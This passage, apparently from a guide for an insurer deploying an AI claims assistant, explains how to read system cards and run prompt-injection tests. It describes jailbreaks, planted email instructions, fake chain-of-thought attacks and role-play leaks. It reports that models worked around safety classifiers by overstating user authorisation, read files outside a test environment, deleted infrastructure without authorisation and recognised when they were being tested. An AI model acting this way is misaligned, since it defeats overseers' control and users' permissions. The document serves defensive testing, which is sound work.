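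The most serious objection is that, in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the closed US models with their developers' filters but the Chinese models without any added filters. CAISI did this to match what a company would get if it ran the weights itself. The comparison is fair as a measure of what each developer delivers, but it can't show whether the US models themselves are harder to attack or just have better filters. An operator that adds good filters to a Chinese model should get better results than CAISI did.

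DeepSeek's own hosted service doesn't seem much better protected against jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* attacked V4 Pro through the official service, using three methods that needed no expertise in machine learning, and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai published no security or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI reported more when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It made the model available through its own service immediately and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. This gave operators up to 12 days to try the model before they could download it.

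Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in two stages of training and removed it from both. Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen.

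| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The figures for the other two models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal measurably reduced the model's hacking ability, but the released version is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", rather than to make the model harmless.

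All of this is capability evaluation, which gives the insurer some idea of the damage a hijacked agent could do. Moonshot does not appear to have reported how often a planted instruction hijacks the model. Outsiders can measure that rate on the released weights, but they can't repeat the comparison in the table because the test is internal and Moonshot hasn't released the other version of K3.1 Pro.

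Removing training data that teaches a harmful skill suits an open release better than training the model to refuse. People who download a model can strip out its refusals, but they have to train a missing skill back in. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) show how easily refusals can be bypassed. The model helped with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers added the same short text to each one. The technique needs more control over the model than chatbot users normally have, so it is mainly useful to people who run their own copy.

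### What an operator gains and lacks

An operator with the weights has the white-box access that closed developers rarely give outsiders. It can inspect the model's internal workings, train it further to resist attacks, and run as many tests as its computers can handle, without the risk of losing an account. Its customers' data also stays off the developer's servers, which is a real advantage. Axios reported in January 2025 that researchers had found a DeepSeek database exposed online, containing chat histories and secret keys.

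The version is also fixed. Nobody else can replace the model, as a provider can with a rented one, so a test result stays relevant until the operator changes something or somebody invents a better attack. An outside tester can check the operator's results on an identical copy.

The drawback is that operators don't get repairs automatically either. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent for every customer at once, but if DeepSeek trains a model that resists hijacking better, each operator has to hear about it, download it, test it and switch over. The developer may not know who runs its model, so it is hard to warn operators about a new attack. An operator without a support contract also has nobody to ask which weaknesses the developer already knows about.

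Attackers can download the same weights and test PDFs on a private copy for weeks, with no monitoring and no risk of a ban, then send the insurer only the one that worked. They would still have to guess the insurer's system prompt, tools and filters, so the insurer should keep those details confidential.

Some models are also too big for most companies to run. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. The insurer would probably rent it from a hosting company, which could change the version, compress the model or add filters. CAISI warns that tests run through such services may give different results from its own, especially for security. The insurer would need a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes.

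### Tests the operator must run itself

CAISI's reports can help an operator choose a model, but they don't cover the operator's application. EN 304 223 would in any case require it to re-run evaluations on a released model before use. For an open-weight model, the insurer's list might look like this:

| Test | What to do |
|---|---|
| Files | Confirm where the weights came from and examine any code that comes with them |
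| Installation | Repeat a benchmark result that the developer published |
| Hijacking | Plant instructions in invented PDFs and emails, first with public attacks and then with attacks written for this application |
| Harmful requests | Try jailbreaks with the operator's own filters on, then off |
| Leaks | Try to extract the system prompt and other customers' records |
| Changes | Repeat the tests after any change to the weights, filters, tools or permissions |

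It is easy to forget to check the files, but public sites host many modified versions of Chinese models, which may have had their refusals removed or a backdoor added. CAISI's results don't apply to these versions. The code supplied with a model also matters because one standard way to load K3.1 Pro, shown on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lets that code run on the operator's computer.

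The installation check comes from CAISI, which reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its own set-up. If the insurer's copy scores much lower than the developer's, the security results from that copy may be wrong too.

To test for hijacking, the insurer can copy CAISI's method by choosing the strongest attacks on one set of invented claims, then measuring how often they succeed on another. A test in which every attack fails doesn't rule out hijacking. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The insurer also needs a tester who rewrites the attacks after each failure.

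None of these tests can rule out a backdoor, even with full access to the weights. The insurer can limit the damage one could do by requiring a person to approve every payment and every email with an attachment.

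## What system cards tell operators: Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

An operator that rents a closed model cannot inspect its weights, so it learns about the developer's security tests mainly from the system card. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a system card on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with one on 17 November. The cards can help the insurer choose a model for its claims assistant, but they cannot replace a test of the assistant itself.

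### Finding the security results

Most of a system card is about subjects other than prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, runs to more than 200 pages. Nine of them cover prompt injection, and 27 cover the model's welfare. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra has two pages on prompt injection and almost 30 on how well monitoring can catch the model misbehaving.

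Important details can be hard to find in such a long document. In the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had begun to limit Claude's effectiveness when users asked for help building the most advanced language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in June. The limit would not matter to the insurer, but a software company that missed the passage might have spent weeks wondering why its results were poor.

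Cards also change after publication. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had added prompt-injection results to a card it first published in June. An operator that read a card on launch day should check the change log for later changes.

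The card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The details of Anthropic's tests below come from the Fable 5.1 card, and OpenAI's latest figures come from its October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other GPT-6 models. Operators can't assume that Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra does at least as well. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to jailbreaks got worse in some tests. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

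### Anthropic's tests

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic gives the headline prompt-injection result for Mythos 5.1. That result is probably a fair guide to Fable too, because Fable's extra safeguards target requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and an instruction to forward ten claims files would be unlikely to trigger them.

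Anthropic tested prompt injection in coding, browser use, and computer use (where the agent operates a whole desktop by looking at the screen). The testing also included red teaming by outsiders. On an external benchmark of indirect injections, Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far.

That is only a ranking, and the insurer needs the success rate behind it. The insurer should look in the card's section on prompt injection for the setting closest to its own, and note how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on.

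Rankings also depend on the test. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But on coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Some of the findings most relevant to the insurer are in other chapters of the Fable 5.1 card. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. One example of such a claim would be a forged payment approval from the head of claims in a PDF. The finding is about people misusing the model, so it may not apply to text in documents, but the insurer still has good reason to include forged approvals in its own tests.

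Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the system prompt there includes safety instructions. The insurer writes its own system prompt, so it won't get this benefit unless it adds similar instructions.

During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The aim was always to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses), but even a low rate can add up because an agent produces many completions for each job. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month with 20 completions each, a rate of 0.01% would mean about 20 such events a month.

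Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 card. METR examined the model's effect on AI research, and another partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. For Fable 5.2, METR tested capabilities and UK AISI contributed to the alignment chapter. The benchmark and the red teaming for prompt injection are the outside work most relevant to the insurer's problem.

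### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports prompt-injection results as robustness scores, where a higher score is better. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Type of test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June card | Connectors | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June card | Function calling | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August update | Direct injection | about 0.05% |
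| GPT-5.6 Sol, August update | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October card | Conflicting instructions | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October card | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna, October card | Conflicting instructions | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, October card | Indirect injection | 4.20% |

The June figures come from NeuralTrust, a security company, and the August figures from TechRepublic. The October figures come from 鲍's Chinese-language report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In the tests of conflicting instructions, the model has to prioritize a higher-ranking instruction, such as the operator's, over a lower-ranking one.

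A connector is a ready-made link to a service such as a mailbox. With function calling, the operator defines its own tools, and the model decides when to use them. The insurer's claims database would almost certainly need function calling, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one time in 11. An operator that looked only at the perfect score for connectors would badly underestimate its risk.

The cheapest model can also be a poor choice for this job. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Luna to free users of ChatGPT, and indirect attacks succeeded against it almost one and a half times as often as against GPT-6 Sol.

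OpenAI's 9% and 3.77% figures for indirect injections come from different tests of the same model, so the difference between them isn't evidence of progress. The comparison between August and October, which shows a drop to 2.87%, is sounder if OpenAI used the same attacks both times.

The scores describe attacks by outsiders, but an agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. The GPT-5.6 card reports that Sol took actions users had not authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, including deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials. NeuralTrust considers this the card's most important security finding. 鲍 reports that in a later test, GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions in its environment 28% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, despite warnings, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without its usual controls around the model, but the insurer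 should still enforce its payment limit in the payment software, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The table of contents in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card lists outside testers under alignment and monitoring but not under robustness. Outsiders tested GPT-6.2 Astra for other dangers. SecureBio tested it for biological misuse and delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access. The AI Security Institute found that, with its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest practice network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The result suggests how much damage a hijacked agent could do if those safeguards failed.

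Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which affects all these scores. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, which makes the results a less reliable guide to real use. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The insurer's test claims should therefore look like real ones, with plausible names, ordinary spelling mistakes and an actual request for money.

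### From one attempt to a hundred

A claimant can send more than one PDF, so the insurer needs to convert these rates to cover repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
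|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct) | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect) | 25.3% | 94.6% |
| 4.20% (GPT-6 Luna, indirect) | 34.9% | 98.6% |

Even against a model that scores 97.13%, an attacker would, on these assumptions, have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 24 PDFs. The difference between Sol and Luna almost disappears after 100 attempts. If the insurer can't limit the number of hostile files it receives, a slightly better model won't protect it for long.

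Independence is a strong assumption, however, and the insurer's risk depends heavily on it. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every attack has a 2% chance each time, in which case at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with a probability of about 87%. It could also mean that 2% of attacks always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sent one randomly chosen PDF 100 times would then still have only a 2% chance of succeeding, while one who had found a working PDF would succeed every time.

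Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Vachhani (2026) discusses in *When Guardrails Fail*, shows that repeated attack attempts can be far from independent. In the computer use tests, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 98% after 20. It was 78.6% after 200, so some test cases resisted every attempt. With the added safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In the coding tests, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the added safeguards.

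These figures are from February 2026 and don't describe Fable 5.2, but they show why a single rate for a whole model is of little use. Attacks on the same model never succeeded in one setting and usually succeeded in another.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failed attempts and can rent the same model to practise on. The first hostile file the insurer sees might be the attacker's five-hundredth attempt. An attacker can also send one working file to every insurer with a similar assistant on the same morning, so the insurers' assistants would fail at the same time.

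### What no successes can prove

Suppose the insurer sends its assistant 300 hostile PDFs and none of them works. To find the highest success rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, it can ask which p would produce 300 failures in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is very close to 3/300, or 1%. More generally, after n trials without a success, the rate could be as high as about 3/n, provided n is reasonably large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

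A result of no successes in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a success rate of 1%, and at that rate the next 100 hostile PDFs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. For the insurer to be 95% confident that the chance over 100 PDFs was below 5%, the success rate would have to be shown to be about 0.05% or less, which takes roughly 5,800 trials without a success.

Running that many trials is affordable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A trial with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost 12 cents, so 5,800 trials would cost about $700. An agent that took ten steps and reread everything at each step would cost about ten times as much.

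Writing enough different attacks takes the most work. If the insurer produces 5,800 files by changing the names and dates in 20 PDFs, it has tested about 20 ideas. If none of them succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14%. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will choose from the same kinds of attack as the testers, but a clever attacker will look for a kind that the testers missed.

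### Developers' automated attackers

Developers also struggle to think of new attacks, and OpenAI has trained models to do it. In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The model could try a draft on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and improve the draft before its final attempt.

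In one attack, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. The user had only asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent found the email while looking through the inbox and followed the instructions. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks but said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The tests in the GPT-5.2 card, from the same month, still used what OpenAI called "known prompt injection attacks". OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, which it introduced in July 2026 and used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use the skills GPT-Red has learned.

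The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own written reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The article also describes a test in which GPT-Red attacked a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini on ten tasks it had not seen in training. GPT-Red got the agent to send out sensitive data in more cases than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI only prompted that model to act as the attacker.

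The improvement against fake reasoning is large. Automated attackers write attacks faster than any team of people could, and they make it practical to test every new version of a model. They can replace much of the routine work of rewording attacks and rerunning old ones, and some of the inventive work, since GPT-Red found a new class of attack.

However, good results against GPT-Red may overstate a model's security. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and it used the GPT-Red method again in the October tests of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A model trained against one attacker may do much better against that attacker than against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red's skills carry over by trying it on a copy of the indirect-injection arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but this measures GPT-Red's range as an attacker. To find out whether the trained models have become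 more secure, someone else needs to attack them with methods OpenAI didn't use in training.

An automated attacker also searches only for the kinds of attack it was built to find. In 2025, CAISI's team took control of ChatGPT Agent by combining a prompt injection with two ordinary software flaws. Training an attacker only to write persuasive text wouldn't teach it to look for those flaws. And because OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red, the insurer can't run it against the claims assistant. The insurer would have to hire testers or use another program, which may be weaker.

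### What the insurer still has to test

For the claims assistant, the cards are most useful at the start, when the insurer can use them to rule out a model that does badly at function calling and to get ideas for attacks to try. Most of the remaining questions depend on parts of the application that only the insurer has.

| Question | Help from the cards | The insurer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist hidden instructions in general? | Rates or rankings by setting | Repeat with PDFs, emails and scanned images |
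| Does the PDF reader pass white text to the model? | None | Hide harmless marker words in a file and see whether the model receives them |
| Can a hijacked assistant send out claims files? | Rates for other tools | Use invented claims and a copy of the mailbox with outgoing messages blocked |
| Will it believe a forged approval? | Anthropic's finding on authorisation | Plant approvals from a manager, a lawyer and the police |
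| Does the payment limit hold? | General results on exceeding authority | Ask for one large payment, then for many small ones |
| Do the defences block honest customers? | Results on harmless requests | Run a few hundred ordinary claims |

The insurer should start with the marker words, which take only minutes to test. If the PDF reader already discards white text, an attack that relies on white text will fail no matter how easily the model follows planted instructions. The attacker could still put the instruction in visible small print or a photograph, so the insurer needs to check each route separately.

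Splitting up the test also makes the results easier to act on. Suppose 30 of 1,000 hostile PDFs cause the model to attempt an email, and a rule that allows emails only to the claimant's registered address stops 29 of them. The attack success rate falls from 3% to 0.1%. More importantly, the insurer can investigate the one email that got through, perhaps because the claimant's registered address had been changed the day before.

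### How complete the cards are

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more than most of the industry. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents. For 25, the developer had published no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. An operator choosing among those agents would often have no test results to compare.

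The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed some criteria between editions, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. The index covers many subjects besides security, such as training data and computing power, and a company could publish a great deal about its training data while leaving out prompt injection. A high score would also not mean that a model is secure. Both studies are older than the November cards.

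Even two good system cards are hard to compare. Anthropic divides its tests into coding, computer use and browser use, while OpenAI's recent headline figures cover conflicting instructions and indirect injection, so the insurer can't directly compare Anthropic's browser result with OpenAI's 2.87%. Developers could solve much of this by reporting results on one shared private benchmark, using the same number of attempts and giving rates with safeguards on and off. Gray Swan's benchmark is an obvious candidate, although the company also sells security products to the developers it would rank.

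Business customers can usually get further documents under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have online trust portals where customers can request documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls for protecting customers' data. Software companies often share summaries of penetration tests this way too.

These documents describe how well the developer protects the data that the insurer sends it, which system cards mostly leave out. They are much less useful for assessing the risk of prompt injection. Even if an auditor confirms that the developer restricts access to its servers and keeps proper logs, the claims assistant could still follow malicious instructions in a PDF it reads. A penetration test of the developer's website wouldn't reveal this weakness either.

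Before signing, the insurer should ask whether the agreement also gives it access to attack results for the exact version it will use, broken down by type of tool. It should ask for both the number of distinct attacks and the number of attempts, since 5,000 rewordings of one trick would make any success rate look more precise than it is. It should also check whether the confidentiality terms allow it to show the results to an outside testing company, whose testers would otherwise have to start without them.

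## Singapore's pilot: operators paired with outside testers

An operator without the staff to test its own application can hire a specialist firm. Singapore began a trial of this arrangement, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in February 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. Most pairs concentrated on accuracy, but a few tested security and published their methods and the hours they spent.

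### How the pilot worked

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed it. The second requirement excludes the in-house teams that might count as independent under EN 304 223. Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation matched the others. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including the UK, the US and Taiwan.

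Five of the pilot's 17 "deployers" had built their applications for business customers to run, so they were really developers. One of the 16 testing firms, Ragas, gave advice but did not partner with a deployer. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with selected users, so the pilot provides little evidence about the pre-deployment testing that EN 304 223 requires.

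Each operator chose which risks mattered most. Fifteen chose inaccurate answers, but only three chose security and three chose improper disclosure of data. Twelve of the applications were for staff, which may explain the low figures for security and disclosure, although an internal assistant can still read email from strangers.

Most testers used their own testing platforms. They could connect to the application through its programming interface or work from anonymised records that the operator sent them. In at least two cases, the operator gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the system used for trials. Confidentiality rules sometimes restricted testers' access to test data, the system prompt or even the application itself.

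### Staff chatbots in several languages

One participant, a high-tech manufacturer that stayed anonymous, had a chatbot that answered employees' questions from internal product documents. The chatbot ran on a version of Mistral-7B with extra training in Chinese. The company worried that the chatbot might reveal trade secrets or its system prompt, produce harmful content, or behave differently in different languages.

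The AI Verify Foundation's *Multilingual Internal Knowledge Bot* (2025) describes how the testing company, Vulcan, analysed the system prompt and had an AI agent write attacks tailored to it, about 40 for each threat in each language. Vulcan ran more than 1,600 cases, half in English and half in Chinese.

Attacks in Chinese succeeded almost twice as often as attacks in English. In one attack, tried in both languages, the attacker asked the chatbot to complete a line of code that would reveal sales commissions. The chatbot refused in English, but in Chinese it produced a list of rates and asked the user to keep them confidential. The most effective of the 28 attack strategies was asking the chatbot to play a character who ignores company policy.

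The foundation did not publish the two success rates. With about 800 cases in each language, 160 successes against 80 would be a clear difference, but 16 against 8 could be chance. Vulcan's scoring also makes the result harder to interpret, because the language model that judged the attacks marked any answer that went along with the attacker's aim as a failure. It would have counted a list of invented commission rates as a leak.

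The manufacturer was advised to mask highly confidential information before adding documents to the chatbot's search index, check each user's right to see each document, and make the safeguards in Chinese as strong as those in English. The foundation doesn't report whether the manufacturer did any of this. It also reports that the test traffic set off the manufacturer's defences against denial-of-service attacks, which temporarily shut down the chatbot's interface. The insurer should warn its IT staff before a test like this.

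Vulcan later tested Jingjai, an assistant that gives staff at the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank information about insurance and benefits. Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than those in English, but with 319 cases in each language, the difference could easily be due to chance.

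Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because the assistant didn't fully understand them. An operator could easily mistake this for good security. To avoid this mistake, Vulcan first checked how well the assistant handled ordinary questions in each language. One request in Romanised Thai still got the assistant to start describing how it retrieves information, which would help an attacker plan the next attempt.

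### A scam checker that reads strangers' messages

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages, images and links that people forward over WhatsApp. An AI agent searches the web, opens pages, scans links and drafts a verdict. Like the insurer's claims assistant, the agent has to read text that a criminal may have written. A scammer could hide an instruction in a message to make the agent call it genuine, or keep the agent so busy with its tools that other users get no answer.

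In the AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025), the British testing firm Advai describes three rounds of attacks. The first used 450 ready-made prompts, most of them from existing collections of prompt injections. For the second, experts wrote 386 prompts by hand. For the third, language models produced 380 variations. Advai ran these repeatedly, for 1,112 queries in total, because the same attack may work only some of the time.

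CheckMate resisted "a variety of adversarial attack vectors", and Advai attributes much of this to the application's design. The system reviews inputs and outputs separately, involves people in the evaluation and allows only a narrow range of answers. It also treats each message as a separate conversation, so an attacker can't build up an attack over several messages. The insurer could copy some of this, for example by limiting the assistant to approving a claim, rejecting it or passing it to a person.

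However, Advai reported no changes to the service and published no success rates, so readers can't tell how many attacks, if any, got past CheckMate. Advai also found that the ready-made prompts were a poor guide to overall robustness because they don't account for an application's own restrictions and review steps. An operator that runs only a public test suite could therefore overestimate or underestimate how robust its application is.

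### A leak found, repaired and retested

The clearest account of an operator's changes comes from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the pilot's successor, which IMDA and the foundation launched in July 2025. City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property group, had built a chatbot called CityInsights for its managers. It covers four kinds of business data, and each manager is allowed to see only some of them. Before the chatbot launched, Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested whether it kept to these limits.

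Knovel used seven accounts with different permissions. It asked questions inside and outside each account's limits and compared the answers with those an authorised account received. The tests covered about 1,000 interactions.

The chatbot generally resisted direct attacks. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, it leaked data only when the tester asked several legitimate questions and then approached the forbidden subject indirectly. It refused the same indirect question at the start of a new session. Knovel also gave the chatbot partly correct information, which it sometimes corrected. At the insurer, a claimant might discuss their own claim and then mention that a neighbour had received $4,000, and the assistant might reply with the real figure.

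CDL used an AI agent to work out what each question was about and check whether the user was allowed to see that data. This is probably why a friendly conversation could weaken the check. Permissions would be much harder to get around this way if the database itself enforced them.

CDL closed the leak and corrected some inconsistent figures, and Knovel ran the tests again. The repairs held, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it reached its answers, which it had previously done properly. Without the retest, CDL could have launched the chatbot without noticing this new problem. Knovel doesn't say how many attacks succeeded before the repair, and its retest can't rule out that a different conversation would still cause a leak.

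### Hours and fees

Many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours. The accounts of individual tests give more detail:

| Application | Tester's time | Operator's time | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's chatbot | Three specialists, within a two-week project | Three managers and a compliance team | Over 1,600 cases |
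| CheckMate | 137 hours | Significant, but not counted | 1,948 prompts and queries |
| Changi Airport's chatbot (one of two tests) | About 50 hours | About 50 hours, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer | About 27,000 prompts |
| FinMate, an assistant for money-laundering investigators | About 120 hours | About 30 hours | 700 samples and queries |
| CityInsights | About 240 hours, including the retest | About 50 hours | About 1,000 interactions |
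| Jingjai | Fewer than three people, about two weeks | Two people, about four weeks | 1,276 cases |

People's time makes up most of the cost. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) lists computing and data costs of only 290 Singapore dollars. If a tester charged US$150 an hour, a test as long as CheckMate's would cost about US$20,000 and one as long as CityInsights' about US$36,000. These rough figures give a small insurer some idea of what to budget, but they leave out the operator's own time, which at Kasikornbank seems to have exceeded the tester's.

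Some firms worked for free in the pilot, presumably to win customers. Vulcan charged by the project, and its price depended on the number of threats and the amount of customisation. The manufacturer paid to run its chatbot during the test. In the sandbox, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation charge nothing for guidance and introductions, according to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). They were also working towards paying part of the tester's fee, and testing in Singapore was one of the criteria.

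### Little help from model developers

The operators seem to have had very little help from the developers of their underlying models. Neither the foundation's main report nor the accounts of the security tests mention any test results from those developers. Tookitaki, the company behind FinMate, got free use of a language model through HPE and used Nvidia's service. This saved money but gave the testers no information about the model's weaknesses.

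One pair tested the underlying model themselves. Fourtitude.ai had built a customer service chatbot on Anthropic's Claude and worried that it might offend religious or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. The testing firm AIDX took 68 questions from Fourtitude.ai, applied ten attack methods to each, and ran the 680 cases on both the chatbot and the model underneath. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much protection the chatbot's own filters add. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) gives the results only in disguised form, but any operator with access to its underlying model can copy the method.

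The developers' results would have helped only up to a point. Resaro, which tested FinMate, writes in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the system around it.

A separate Singapore project did involve a large developer. *AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes how Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents for tasks such as software quality checks and social assistance. A developer that takes part can explain and repair its own technology, but the testing was not independent because Google sells AI agents.

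### Test data, inner steps and automated judges

Participants found it surprisingly hard to decide what to test. Some, such as Standard Chartered and its tester PwC, started with a full list of risks and rated each one. Changi Airport started with what mattered most to the airport and its passengers. Changi's approach is often faster, but the operator may have to justify its choices afterwards.

The most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or making realistic test data. Sending more prompts doesn't solve this on its own. At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts, but its tool was largely designed to test models, not complete chatbots with filters. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) recommends adding application-specific techniques to cover more kinds of prompt injection.

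Testers can also underestimate how many cases they need. In the foundation's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes roughly 92,000 prompts.

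Participants also learned to test an application's intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital uses a model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up examinations. Its tester, SoftServe, first compared the final output with a doctor's answer. It then checked whether the model had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. These extra checks, which used ordinary code instead of a second language model, help locate errors. Knowing the intermediate steps also helps attackers. Advai refined its attacks on CheckMate by studying how the agent passed work from one step to the next.

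Almost every tester used a language model as a judge (14 according to the main report's text, 13 according to its table), because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. These judges need careful checking. Guardrails AI adjusted its judges for Changi Airport three or four times before they matched the agreed criteria. Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge's reasoning is hard to audit, and that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family as the model under test, although PwC had not observed such bias.

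For many security tests, the insurer can tell whether an attack worked without having a model judge it. Its mail server, for example, can record whether the assistant tried to send a claims file to a stranger.

### Volunteers, sellers and missing results

The participants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in testing than most operators. The pilot therefore can't show how common such tests are. Many operators probably don't run them, since nearly half the businesses in DSIT's UK survey had no cyber security practices specific to AI.

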